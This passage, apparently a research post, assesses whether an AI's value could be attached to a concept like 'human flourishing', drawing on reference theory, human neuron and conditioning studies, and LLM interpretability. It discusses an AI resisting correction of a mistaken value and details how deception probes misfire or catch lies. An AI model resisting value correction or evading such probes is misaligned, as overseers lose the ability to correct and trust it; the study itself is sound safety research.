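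They also argue that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for an internal state to stand for a thing. If implants recorded everything millions of people see, hear and do, a network trained to predict the recordings would link the word "dog" to barking and fur. But the recorded barks and images are themselves representations, and someone would still have to explain what connects them to dogs. This makes it less likely that Byrnes's robot body would settle what F means just by giving the AI more senses. F's meaning would depend instead on whether training selected F for information about how people's lives were going.

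A matching structure isn't enough either. Language models arrange their representations of colour words much as colours are arranged in colour space, but with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, one can match almost any two collections. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) agrees that such a correspondence isn't enough by itself, though it takes seriously the possibility that text-only models represent the real world. So even if a structure inside the AI matched the results of a national survey of well-being, it might represent how people answer surveys rather than well-being itself.

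*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* challenges the argument from ratings. It concludes that the states of a model trained only on text represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. This may matter little for uranium, because raters can look up the facts, but it matters a great deal for flourishing. Raters have no reference book to check answers about the good life against, so training would favour states that track their approval, as in the case of Yudkowsky's strawberry labeller.

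*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) is more skeptical. It argues that language models operate in a "quoted environment", where they learn patterns in what people say about the world and never compare a sentence with the world itself. Harnad also rejects Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution. In his view, a text-only model has no starting point for giving its words meaning, because none of them are connected to direct experience. Byrnes's AI, which would also learn from what it sees, might satisfy him.

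*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Even without understanding, reference would help someone who wants to edit an AI's values, because it would give them a pattern connected to the right thing. But Coelho Mollo and Millière now raise the possibility that a model's states represent features of the world that people have no concept for. F might then track something that has no name in any language and that usually occurs with flourishing, but not in some situations nobody has yet seen.

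### The paper moon

These theories bear on an argument in the comments under Byrnes's plan. Byrnes claimed that a moon-lover would never settle for a paper circle on the ceiling, and a commenter replied that people do this sort of thing all the time. The commenter argued that if you can perceive the moon only as a white circle overhead, you will protect a white circle, and a paper one will do. The commenter compared this to bodybuilders who inject oil into their arms to look muscular, and to people who say they value peace and harmony but avoid every argument, so their quarrels never get resolved.

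Byrnes answered that a person can value the actual moon without seeing it, and can even care about creatures too far away to ever affect them. He thought the commenter had treated three different failures as one. In the first, the designers give value to the wrong concept, such as a person saying "human flourishing" in a video. In the second, the AI acts on its short-term preferences in ways that frustrate its long-term ones. In the third, it fails to get what it wants because it acts on mistaken beliefs. He saw avoiding arguments as partly the second failure and perhaps partly the third. The first seemed to him to have no real human counterpart, because a man who wants enormous arms and injects them with oil is getting what he wants.

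The commenter explained that the point was really about representation, not eyesight. Someone who doesn't know what the moon is has no way to represent it, and so can't care about it. Someone who can't tell a happy smile from a pained one can, in practice, care only about the shape of people's lips. The commenter also doubted that the three failures were separate. For example, if someone buys a burrito from a dubious stand, enjoys it, and spends the next four hours in the bathroom, one could say that a short-term desire won, that they had a mistaken belief about the burrito, or that they valued the wrong thing.

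On the simple causal theory, the commenter is right about the moon. The paper circle triggers the person's moon concept, so the concept means "moon or paper circle", and the person who protects the paper has made no mistake. But the theory has trouble explaining how Byrnes can think about distant creatures, which cause nothing in his brain. Presumably he combines concepts he already has, such as "creature" and "far away", as people might combine a horse and a horn to think of a unicorn. This explains how he can care about the creatures, but it is less useful for his plan, which needs a single concept to edit.

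Asymmetric dependence at first supports Byrnes. A paper circle triggers the moon concept only because the moon does, so the concept means the moon, and a person who applies it to the paper is mistaken. But the moon and the paper circle both trigger the concept through the same white, round image. If that image stopped triggering the concept, neither would trigger it by sight, so the concept might mean the image instead. A theory based on function gives different answers for different people. A sailor's moon concept helped with the tides, which a paper circle does not cause, so it means the moon. For someone who had only ever looked up and admired the view, a paper circle would have done just as well, so the concept's function does not single out the moon.

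On Kripke's account, Byrnes is right about anyone who learned the word "moon" from other people. They refer to the moon even while pointing at the ceiling, so their mistake is an example of the third failure. The commenter is still right that they will guard the paper until someone corrects them. Until then, the first and third failures can look the same. After the correction, the person with a mistaken belief loses interest in the paper, while the person who values white circles keeps guarding it. The commenter pointed out that this person even has a reason to resist the correction, because giving up a circle within reach for a distant rock would leave them worse off by their present values.

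People sometimes get over such mistakes through experience. A child who loves sweets eats too many, feels sick, and comes to want fewer. In Byrnes's account, the child's brainstem responds to the sickness with negative reward, which lowers the value of the thought of eating lots of sweets. He deliberately gave his AI almost nothing of this kind, apart from the single edit that makes it value human flourishing. If that edit makes the AI value the wrong concept, such as speeches, the AI has no similar negative reward to correct the mistake.

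## What words call up in people, and where a value attached to a word spreads

Byrnes's AI would learn about the world in roughly the way he thinks a human brain does, so researchers can test some of his plan's assumptions about words by studying people. They have recorded neurons while patients read a famous person's name. They have also trained people to react to one word, then checked which other words produced the same reaction.

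### Neurons that respond to a face and a name

Surgeons sometimes put fine wires into the brains of people with severe epilepsy for a week or more to find out where their seizures start. The wires can pick up individual neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed eight such patients pictures of famous people, animals and buildings. When a neuron responded to a picture, they later showed the patient different pictures of the same person or thing. They recorded from 993 units, each of which was one neuron or a few that the equipment couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to varied pictures of the same person or thing.

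One neuron in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other people in the costume. It also responded to the letters "Halle Berry", which look nothing like her.

Another unit responded to photographs of the Sydney Opera House and to the words "Sydney Opera", but also to photographs of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. It seems more natural to say that the unit stood for the opera house and the patient had made a mistake than to say that it meant "opera house or temple". The second reading follows if a pattern means whatever triggers it.

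Quian Quiroga's group later added spoken names, in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), and found that such responses can develop within a day or two. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the results for one neuron, which responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Smells can trigger such responses too. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word.

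Most neurons that respond to a picture don't respond to the name. In a 2005 study, only 8 of the 132 responsive units did both, though the researchers didn't show names in every session. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 (27 per cent) also responded to the matching written name. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) examines 47 cases in which a unit responded to a particular person. In 28 per cent of them, the unit responded to varied pictures, the written name and the spoken name.

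Quian Quiroga's and Niediek's teams both first found pictures that activated a neuron, then tested whether the name activated it too. A designer who starts from the phrase "human flourishing" instead needs to know how many of the neurons that respond to a name also respond to the thing it names. The teams' method would have missed most neurons that respond only to words.

Rey and colleagues also tested whether a neuron responds to a name in the same way as to a face. They presented each picture and name 30 times and compared pairs of stimuli for the same person only when the unit had responded to both.

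| Pair | Pairs that differed in strength of response | Pairs that differed in timing |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| Picture and written name | 35% | 44% |
| Picture and spoken name | 37% | 55% |

The researchers think names and pictures probably reach these neurons through different parts of the cortex. So even a neuron that responds to both a person's picture and their name may carry some trace of which one the patient encountered.

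A single one of these neurons can also respond to several things that the person associates with each other. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the best-known one, which responded to photographs of Jennifer Aniston, also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes a neuron that responded both to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* Showing a patient two pictures together can create a link like this within hours. If an AI learned in the same way, its pattern for human flourishing might come to include a politician who mentioned flourishing in every speech.

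The neurons are active in memory too. Niediek and colleagues had 17 patients learn a short illustrated story and then recall its characters and objects in order. Neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the seconds before the matching picture appeared on the screen, when the patient was only remembering it. This is good evidence that they represent more than the look of a picture or word. But it also means that their activity doesn't indicate whether the person is present, so an AI that valued such activity could produce it just by remembering someone.

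The method also favours things that people can photograph. Of the 51 consistent units in the 2005 experiment, 38 responded to people, 6 to buildings, 5 to animals and 2 to foods. Even if the brain has a neuron for justice, this method would not find it, because nobody can photograph justice.

### Words in sentences

In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of words. They recorded from the left prefrontal cortex of patients who listened to sentences while awake during brain surgery. They sorted the words into nine groups, such as food, animals and actions, and found that 14 per cent of 133 neurons responded selectively to one or two of the groups. They could identify a word's group from these neurons' activity 31 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing.

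They then compared pairs of words that sound the same, such as "sun" and "son", with pairs that sound different but belong to the same group, such as "son" and "dad". Across 115 neurons, activity differed more between the words that sound the same, so it followed meaning more closely than sound, at least for meanings as broad as "family" and "nature".

The neurons responded more selectively when patients heard the words in sentences. Jamali and colleagues scored each neuron's selectivity from 0, for equal responses to every group of words, to 1, for a response to only one group. When patients heard the same words in random order, the average for nine selective neurons fell from 0.34 to 0.19. If an AI works similarly, designers would do better to record its internal activity as it processes sentences containing "human flourishing" than as it processes the phrase alone.

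*Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations*, a study of patients reading sentences, found that hippocampal neurons selective for a particular noun became active again when the patients read a pronoun that referred to it. The shape of the word can't explain this, since a pronoun like "she" usually looks and sounds nothing like the name it replaces.

However, Yan and Hayden (2026) report that hippocampal neurons respond to many unrelated words, so it would be a mistake to picture one neuron for each word. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had suspected that the neurons they recorded also responded to more than one thing. They had about half an hour with each patient and could show only about 90 pictures in a session. If each neuron responded to just one person, they were extremely unlikely to have that person's picture with them.

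### "Dog" and a bark

Designers could also play the AI a natural sound, such as a bark, instead of giving it the word "dog". Edmiston and Lupyan (2013), in *Verbal and Nonverbal Cues Activate Concepts Differently, at Different Times*, argue that the two cues activate knowledge about dogs in systematically different ways, even if they point to the same concept. One likely reason is that a bark comes from a particular dog, perhaps a large one, while the word "dog" covers both poodles and mastiffs.

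*Spoken words affect visual object recognition* (Morucci, Giannelli and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Basque speakers who had learned Spanish after the age of three. Participants heard either a natural sound, such as a frog's croak, or the Basque or Spanish word for the same thing. A second after the sound or word ended, a picture appeared, and they pressed a button to say whether it matched. The 22 people in the final analysis answered roughly 8 per cent faster after a Basque word than after a natural sound, and roughly 6 per cent faster after a Spanish one. They were right about 98 per cent of the time, so the words made them slightly faster at a task they could already do. Before the picture appeared, certain brain rhythms at the back of the head were also stronger after a word than after a natural sound, which the researchers take as a sign that the word had prepared the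 visual system.

This suggests that a word is a good way to call up a general category, but it may be a worse way to find that category in a recording of brain activity. *Dynamic Time-Locking Mechanism in the Cortical Representation of Spoken Words* describes an attempt to decode the meanings of sounds from people's brain activity. The decoder chose between two categories of meaning and was right 81 per cent of the time for natural sounds and 58 per cent for spoken words, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Yet the listeners noticed more of the immediate repetitions of a meaning among the words (94 per cent) than among the sounds (78 per cent).

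The sounds themselves may have made decoding easier, since animal noises may resemble each other in ways that the words "cow" and "sheep" do not. Whatever the reason, a listener can understand a word while someone with a recording of their brain struggles to tell what it meant. Byrnes's programmers would be in the same position as the person with the recording.

### Understanding beyond the language network

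The part of the brain, or of an AI, that someone records may also matter. The human language network is a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to speech and writing but not to arithmetic or music. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue that this network alone gives only a shallow understanding. Its activity is similar for a sentence and its paraphrases or translations, so it represents more than particular words. But it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, and people with severe damage to it can still reason about the world.

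In their view, the network represents how people talk about things. Deeper understanding requires it to pass information to other regions, which build models of the minds, objects and places that a sentence describes. They call this transfer *exportation*.

The best evidence concerns how people think about other people's minds. A region on the right side of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responds when someone reads about what a character believes, even if the reader has no question to answer. It also responds to silent films that require thinking about what someone has in mind, so it isn't part of the language network. It isn't a general reasoning area either, because it doesn't respond strongly to a similar passage that calls for an inference about a physical object.

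The evidence for other regions is weaker. Verbal problems about physical events seem to engage the areas people use to judge whether a stack of blocks will fall, but only a few studies have tested this. A well-known experiment found that "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas in or near those that control the mouth, arm and leg, but researchers still disagree about when this happens and whether understanding requires it. Nobody yet knows whether reading a description of a face activates the area that responds to seen faces. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that some studies have found no exportation, and that activity in one of these regions doesn't prove that someone has understood, since a person can try to picture a confusing description and fail.

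(Jamali's recordings don't settle the matter, because that part of the prefrontal cortex contains pieces of the language network and of several others.)

If Casto and colleagues are right and an AI's mind has a similar division, a recording made while it processes "human flourishing" might capture mostly its knowledge of how people use the phrase. They suggest that exportation becomes more likely when a passage is long or the listener cares about it. For example, people who hear a doctor explain the treatments for a disease may think about those treatments much more fully after learning that they have the disease. So designers might learn more by asking the AI to work out whether a particular family is flourishing than by giving it a hundred speeches that contain the phrase.

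### Training a response on one word

Recording what a word activates doesn't show what would happen if someone attached a value to it. Psychologists have tested something similar by training people to respond to one word and then measuring their response to others. In 1939, Gregory Razran reported that after he trained people to salivate at four words, some of the response transferred to synonyms and to homophones, which are words that sound the same. Testing both gives an estimate of how much of the response depends on a word's meaning and how much on its sound.

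Riess (1940), in *Semantic Conditioning Involving the Galvanic Skin Reflex*, repeated the experiment with Razran's words, measuring changes in the skin's electrical resistance instead of saliva. He showed students at Hunter College a word on a typed card and sounded a loud buzzer with it. He continued until the word alone produced at least three times its original reaction on three out of four trials. He then tested the synonym and the homophone, and calculated how much the reaction to each had grown since before the training.

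| Trained word | Gain | Homophone | Gain | Synonym | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| style | 633% | stile | 33% | fashion | 33% |
| freeze | 220% | frieze | 140% | chill | 190% |
| surf | 255% | serf | 76% | wave | 147% |
| urn | 276% | earn | 129% | vase | 194% |
| Mean | 346% | | 94.5% | | 141% |

On average, the synonyms gained 41 per cent as much as the trained words, and the homophones gained 27 per cent as much. These proportions depend heavily on "style", which only four students learned. Without it, they rise to 71 and 46 per cent. Either way, the homophones gained about two-thirds as much as the synonyms, which is a large share for words unrelated in meaning to the trained words. The homophones also shared most of their letters with the trained words, which the students could see because they read the words.

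A more serious problem is that Riess gave no results for unrelated words after the training, and several sessions with a loud buzzer might have made people jumpy about any card. If jumpiness accounted for 60 percentage points of every gain (an invented figure), meaning would have contributed 81 points and sound 34.5, less than half as much. The experiment supports the claim that the response spread to both kinds of word better than it supports any particular ratio between them.

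In *An Objective Investigation of the Dynamics of Semantic Systems*, Luria and Vinogradova (1959) told Russian schoolchildren to press a button whenever they heard *koshka* ("cat"). They measured the blood vessels in a finger of the other hand, which contract when something catches a person's attention. The vessels also contracted at the words for "kitten", "mouse", "dog" and "animal". They didn't contract at unrelated words such as "glass", or at *okoshko* ("window") and *kroshka* ("crumb"), which sound like *koshka*. Words more closely and obviously connected to cats produced a stronger reaction.

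In these children, the reaction followed meaning much more closely than it had in Riess's students. But it also spread from cats to dogs and mice, which are associated with cats but aren't kinds of cat. If value spread in the same way from "human flourishing", some of it would go to wealth, holidays and self-help books.

The balance between meaning and sound also varied among listeners. Luria and Vinogradova tested 15 children with intellectual disabilities. Those with milder disabilities reacted quickly to words that sounded similar, and after as long as seven or eight seconds to words related in meaning. Many of those with more severe disabilities reacted mainly to sound. They reacted to *myshka*, "little mouse", which ends like *koshka*, "cat", but not to *mysh*, "mouse".

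A drug could have a similar effect in adults. Luria and Vinogradova describe earlier experiments in which a researcher named Schwarz trained people so that their eyes became less sensitive to light when they heard *doktor*. The response normally transferred to two other Russian words for a physician and not to *diktor* ("announcer"). After a dose of the sedative chloral hydrate, it transferred to *diktor* instead of the synonyms. Because the balance between meaning and sound varies in people, designers could not assume a single human ratio for an AI. They would have to measure it in the AI they had built, and perhaps again after more training.

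### Changing how people feel about a name

In *Attitudes Established by Classical Conditioning*, Staats and Staats tried to make names seem pleasant or unpleasant. This is closer to what Byrnes has in mind than a skin reaction to a buzzer, which isn't an opinion about anything. Their students saw the names of nationalities on a screen while repeating words the experimenter spoke. For half of the students, "Dutch" always came with pleasant words, such as "gift" and "happy", and "Swedish" with unpleasant ones, such as "bitter" and "failure". The other half had the reverse. Each name appeared 18 times with a different word each time, so the words paired with it had only their pleasantness or unpleasantness in common. A second experiment used "Tom" and "Bill".

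Afterwards, the students rated each name from 1 (pleasant) to 7 (unpleasant). Names paired with pleasant words averaged 2.25 in both experiments, while those paired with unpleasant words averaged about 3.0 for the nationalities and 3.8 for the men's names. The differences were statistically significant, though modest for the nationalities.

Only the rating of "Swedish" changed with the words students heard it with, from an average of 1.83 with pleasant words to 3.42 with unpleasant ones. "Dutch" averaged 2.67 in both cases. The two groups also differed in how they rated names overall, and Staats and Staats couldn't explain why.

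The experimenters concluded that the students had acquired these attitudes without realising it. At the end, they had asked all 93 students to write down any thoughts about the experiment, and they excluded the 17 whose comments showed they had noticed the pattern. The conclusion about awareness depends on those comments, and a student could have noticed the pattern without mentioning it and marked the scale in the way the experimenter seemed to want.

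Staats and Staats acknowledged that they had changed how students rated the word "Dutch" but hadn't shown that anyone would treat a Dutch person differently. They thought people probably would, and cited a Russian study from the 1930s in which a response trained on a word carried over to the object it named. This limit matters more for Byrnes's plan, because his story about someone who comes to love the moon after hearing it praised assumes that the value carries over from the name to the thing.

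### Fear that spreads through a category

Value can also spread between things that don't resemble each other. In *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, people first learned, through a matching task, to sort arbitrary stimuli into two categories. The researchers then paired one member of one category with electric shocks. Participants came to expect a shock from every member of that category, and their skin reacted more strongly to all of them than to members of the other category. In *Words putting pain in motion*, Bennett, Meulders and colleagues (2015) suspected that this kind of learning might help explain why people with chronic pain often fear movements that have never hurt them.

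This gives reason to hope that a value attached to one concept will spread to the right cases without separate training for each. But the value would spread just as easily through a category that groups the wrong things together. If an AI had learned to group human flourishing with speeches about it, a value attached to either might spread to the other.

The fear faded most when participants repeatedly saw the original stimulus without a shock, which led them to expect fewer shocks from the whole category. When they instead saw a different member of the category without a shock, their skin still reacted more strongly to the original. If value in an AI behaved similarly, making speeches less attractive might not fix an AI that had come to value them too much. Its designers might have to correct the value they first attached.

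These fears fade, so they are very different from a lasting goal. Luria and Vinogradova's schoolchildren stopped reacting to "cat" after 20 to 40 repetitions, but a person who loves the moon still loves it after hearing the word forty times. The students whose skin reacted to "urn" also didn't start making plans about urns. Byrnes's edit would change the function that scores an AI's plans, so it could affect much more than a reflex, and any share of the value that went to the sound of the phrase would influence those plans too.

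## What the word-evoked pattern tracks in AI models

Luria and Vinogradova had to judge from the blood vessels in a child's finger whether the child was reacting to a word's sound or its meaning. Researchers can look for the two separately inside a language model. They can also check whether a pattern they found with a word still responds when the word is absent.

### Spelling and meaning

To predict the next word, a language model often has to repeat something from earlier in the text. It does this with *attention heads*, small components that carry information from one position to another. Some heads copy the exact token, which helps the model repeat an unfamiliar surname, while others copy a word's meaning.

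Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used both kinds of head as filters in Llama-2-7b, a small model from Meta. Each head reads from the network's activity with one matrix, V, and writes its result back with another, O. Adding up the products for 80 heads of one kind gives a filter:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

Multiplying the activity for a word by L keeps mostly what those heads would have passed on. The researchers tested the filters with word arithmetic. If the network represents the step from a country to its capital in the same way for every country, then

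L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China) ≈ L(Beijing)

A result counted as a success when the right answer was closer to it than any other word in the task. The filter made from meaning-copying heads succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the unfiltered activity. The filter made from token-copying heads did better on changes of spelling, such as using "code" and "coding" to get from "dance" to "dancing". Both filters could handle plural nouns like "cows", but only the token filter could handle verb forms like "searches", perhaps because that ending has more to do with grammar than meaning.

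The heads were selected for what they copied, not for how well they did arithmetic, so this is good evidence that spelling and meaning occupy largely different parts of the activity. The network's own copying also provides a rough way to label the shared concept (C) and the word form (W), which had no labels in the earlier invented network. Designers could record the activity for "human flourishing" and pass it through the meaning filter to remove much of W.

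The filter wouldn't remove everything it is meant to remove. It keeps whatever the meaning-copying heads pass on, which may include the fact that someone is giving a speech. The separation also isn't clean, because in principle each filter lets through all 4,096 dimensions of the activity. However, the arithmetic worked just as well when the researchers kept only the strongest 256.

Newer models give similar results. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did the same kind of arithmetic in models such as Llama-3.3-70B and had a trained network describe the resulting vector in words. When the researchers took the activity at the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the right answer. Some of these might have been right without the arithmetic, since a description of "Baghdad" may mention Iraq anyway. When the researchers excluded cases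 where one word gave the answer away, the figure was still 77 to 82 per cent.

Translation provides another test, because "flourishing" and its French equivalent share a meaning but not a spelling. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) cites work by Dumas and colleagues, who copied activity from one translation prompt into another. They argued from the results that a model's representation of a concept can be separated from the language the model is about to write in. If that holds for "human flourishing", recordings in other languages would share C, but not W, with the English ones.

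### Labels and pictures

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple and showed it to CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Other researchers later split CLIP's representation of a picture into a part that mostly registers written words and a part that mostly ignores them. So the two kinds of information were largely separable inside the network, even though its answer mixed them up.

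*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma-3-27B, a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and replies in text. The study made two directions for each of 150 concepts that are easy to picture, such as dogs and pizzas. The first came from the prompt "Tell me about" the thing, following Lindsey's recipe, and the second came from the model's activity while it processed a picture of the thing.

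The researchers then checked which word direction was closest to each picture direction. The closest one belonged to the same concept only 4 per cent of the time at layer 13 of the model's 62 layers, but 67 per cent of the time at layer 53. So if designers use a word to find a direction in an early layer, that direction might respond very little when a camera shows the model the thing itself. Later layers would be a better place to look, but they also prepare the model's output, so some of the agreement between word and picture directions there may come from the thing's name.

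The picture and word directions also had different effects when the researchers added them back into the network. They showed the model a plain grey image and added a picture direction at layer 21, in the positions where the model processes the image. The model then reported seeing the missing object in nearly half of the trials. When they added the word direction there instead, the model never reported seeing or thinking of the object, at any layer or strength they tried.

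Dogs and pizzas are easy cases because a picture can show them completely. Designers who wanted to find a direction for human flourishing from pictures would probably choose scenes such as picnics, which show only part of it.

### Situations that nobody names

A description can take the place of a picture. Cárdenas Piepereit gave three small language models descriptions of 200 objects that left out the objects' names, and compared the activity after each description with the activity after the object's name. When ranked against ten other names of similar familiarity, the right name did better than chance in all three models and with every type of description. Copying the activity from a description into another prompt also made the model more likely to produce the name.

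Other measurements gave weaker results. When the model had to put the copied activity into words, it did little better than guessing. Copying the activity at a single position halfway through the network had only a weak effect. The prompts also ended with "This object is called", so the models were about to say the name. Some of the match may come from preparing to say it, the same by-product that complicates Lindsey's vectors.

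A study of emotions avoids much of this difficulty, and happiness is closer to flourishing than a household object is. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed the directions in which activity varies most during unemotional text.

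They then gave the model messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, a parent reports a daughter's first steps, and in another, someone says their dog died that morning after fourteen years together. The vectors for the intended emotions generally responded strongly.

These messages still contain words that often accompany an emotion, such as "passed away". A better test is a message whose writer feels great, has taken some Tylenol, no longer has any pain and would like help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose. In the later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which can kill, than when it was 1,000. The writer expresses only cheerful feelings, so the vector must respond to what the situation means.

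The study also bears on the problem that "no one is flourishing" might activate the concept of flourishing as strongly as "everyone is flourishing" does. In the early layers, "feeling" an emotion and "not feeling" it activated the emotion's vector to a similar degree, but by the late layers, activation for the negated version had fallen to nearly zero. So a designer who records from a late layer may get a pattern that distinguishes the presence of happiness from a mention of it.

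### Whose happiness

It is less clear whose happiness the pattern represents. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply. In one, the user is sure their chest pains are nothing to worry about. At the end of the user's message, the activity of the emotion vectors mostly reflected the user's emotion, but just before the reply it reflected the reply's emotion. The activity just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotion in the reply, compared with 0.59 for the activity at the end of the user's message.

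In dialogues, the model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other speaker's. It used the same directions for characters called "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set was specific to Claude or the user. When a text referred to someone again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, much as neurons in the hippocampus respond to a pronoun.

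The researchers also looked for a pattern that stays active as long as a character is in an emotional state, even while the character talks about other things. They trained a classifier to choose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 76 per cent of the time when characters hid their emotions and 39 per cent when they discussed a neutral topic. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion, and the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of its training examples.

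The "happy" vector therefore tracks the happiness that matters for predicting the next few words, as one might expect of a network trained for prediction. It responds to more than the word "happy" or talk of happiness, but happy people have no effect on it unless the text is about them. An AI that valued this vector could satisfy that value by writing cheerful dialogue.

### Lies, and lines in a play

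Deception is a harder test than happiness because a lie and a harmless falsehood can use exactly the same words. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two deception probes that other researchers had trained on Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on facts that the model completed when told to be honest or deceptive, and the other on examples of characters who had a reason to lie. They ran both probes on non-deceptive text and counted the false alarms.

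| What the model was doing | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only", making counterfactual statements, or reciting an actor's line | 87–100% with both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% with the instruction probe, 96% with the character probe |
| Speaking as a visiting alien, or paraphrasing or translating someone else's lie | Under 36% with both probes |

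In the recital, the model plays a student in a rehearsal and says that its grandmother had urgent surgery. The probes classified this as deception nearly every time.

Topic alone doesn't explain the results in the table, though the researchers who trained the probes had acknowledged that the probes might respond to the topic of deception rather than to deception itself. A translation of an employee's lie about being ill seldom set off the probes, even though it is as much about deception as the student's excuse. Falsehood may explain more. In the sarcasm and the guessing game, the model says something untrue in its own turn, whereas the alien in the published example correctly says that Russia is the largest country. Gupta and colleagues list role-play, false content and topic as possible explanations without choosing among them, and warn that other probes might behave differently.

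One source of the trouble is the labels. Suppose researchers tell a model to be honest in half of the training examples and deceptive in the other half, then label each example by its instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often this label agrees with whether the model actually lied:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Each d is the proportion of answers in which the model lies under that instruction. If it lies 5 per cent of the time when told to be honest and 75 per cent when told to deceive, the label is right 85 per cent of the time. If it always obeys, the labels are always right, but this doesn't help the researchers, because "the model is lying" and "someone told the model to lie" then fit the examples equally well and the probe may learn either. In the game the paper studied, probes trained on such labels didn't consistently rank the model's actual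 lies above its honest answers.

Two other studies suggest that the choice of examples matters a great deal. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated truthful answers almost perfectly from lies the model was instructed to tell. It barely separated truthful answers from lies that nobody had asked for, as one would expect if it had learned to detect the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and concluded, more favorably, that those trained on pairs of instructions detect an intent to deceive. But it found no probe that worked for every kind of deception. On one set of questions about known facts, matching the probe to the kind of lie raised its score from 0.374 to 0.697, where guessing gives 0.5.

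Researchers can design the examples to prevent these shortcuts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) trains a probe on simple facts, and some questions tell the model to state the opposite of the truth. Answering those questions truthfully means disobeying the user, so the probe can't identify honesty by detecting obedience.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 163,016 transcripts, looking for statements that the model believes are false, regardless of intent. In many transcripts, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and both the first answer and the reply to the follow-up may be true or false. The label depends on the last reply, so a transcript in which the model lies and then admits it counts as honest. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting that the conversation contains a lie.

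Their most telling test used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one of them had it, so its denial was a lie. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, which left nothing in the transcripts to distinguish the lie from the truth. Their largest probe still caught 94 per cent of the lies, with false alarms on 3 per cent of the honest denials. The probe might have detected some unrelated difference between the two models, but that would be a surprising coincidence, because it was trained on quite different falsehoods. This is strong evidence that a detector can track whether a model is lying, and not only whether the text is about lying.

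The result also gives some hope for Byrnes's first-person problem. Other models or people had written nearly all of the training transcripts, yet the probe detected the tested model's own lies. However, the transcripts presented the lies they contained as the model's own turns in a conversation, so they weren't quite like a video of Alice deceiving Bob. The probe would also be hard to use for Byrnes's edit, because it is a small network that combines activity from six layers and many positions, and Byrnes needs a single pattern that he can give a value.

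*AgentDecept* (2026) used a probe to read the activity of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it went back over records of what Google's Gemini had done. The probe scored 0.979 at telling falsified records from others, where 1 is perfect. But GLM wasn't deceiving anyone, so the score measures how well it recognises deception by another model. An AI that gave this pattern a very low value might stop reading about fraud but continue to commit it. The probe was also a weaker detector than its score suggests. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the cases. At 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent.

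### Defining a concept and applying it

A designer might hope to check whether an AI has the right concept by asking it for a definition. This often works with people, since someone who can explain what a haiku is will usually recognise one.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same is true of AI. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. When asked to classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, the models were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper's figure is 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1. When asked to write or edit examples of these concepts, the models failed 40 per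 cent of the time.

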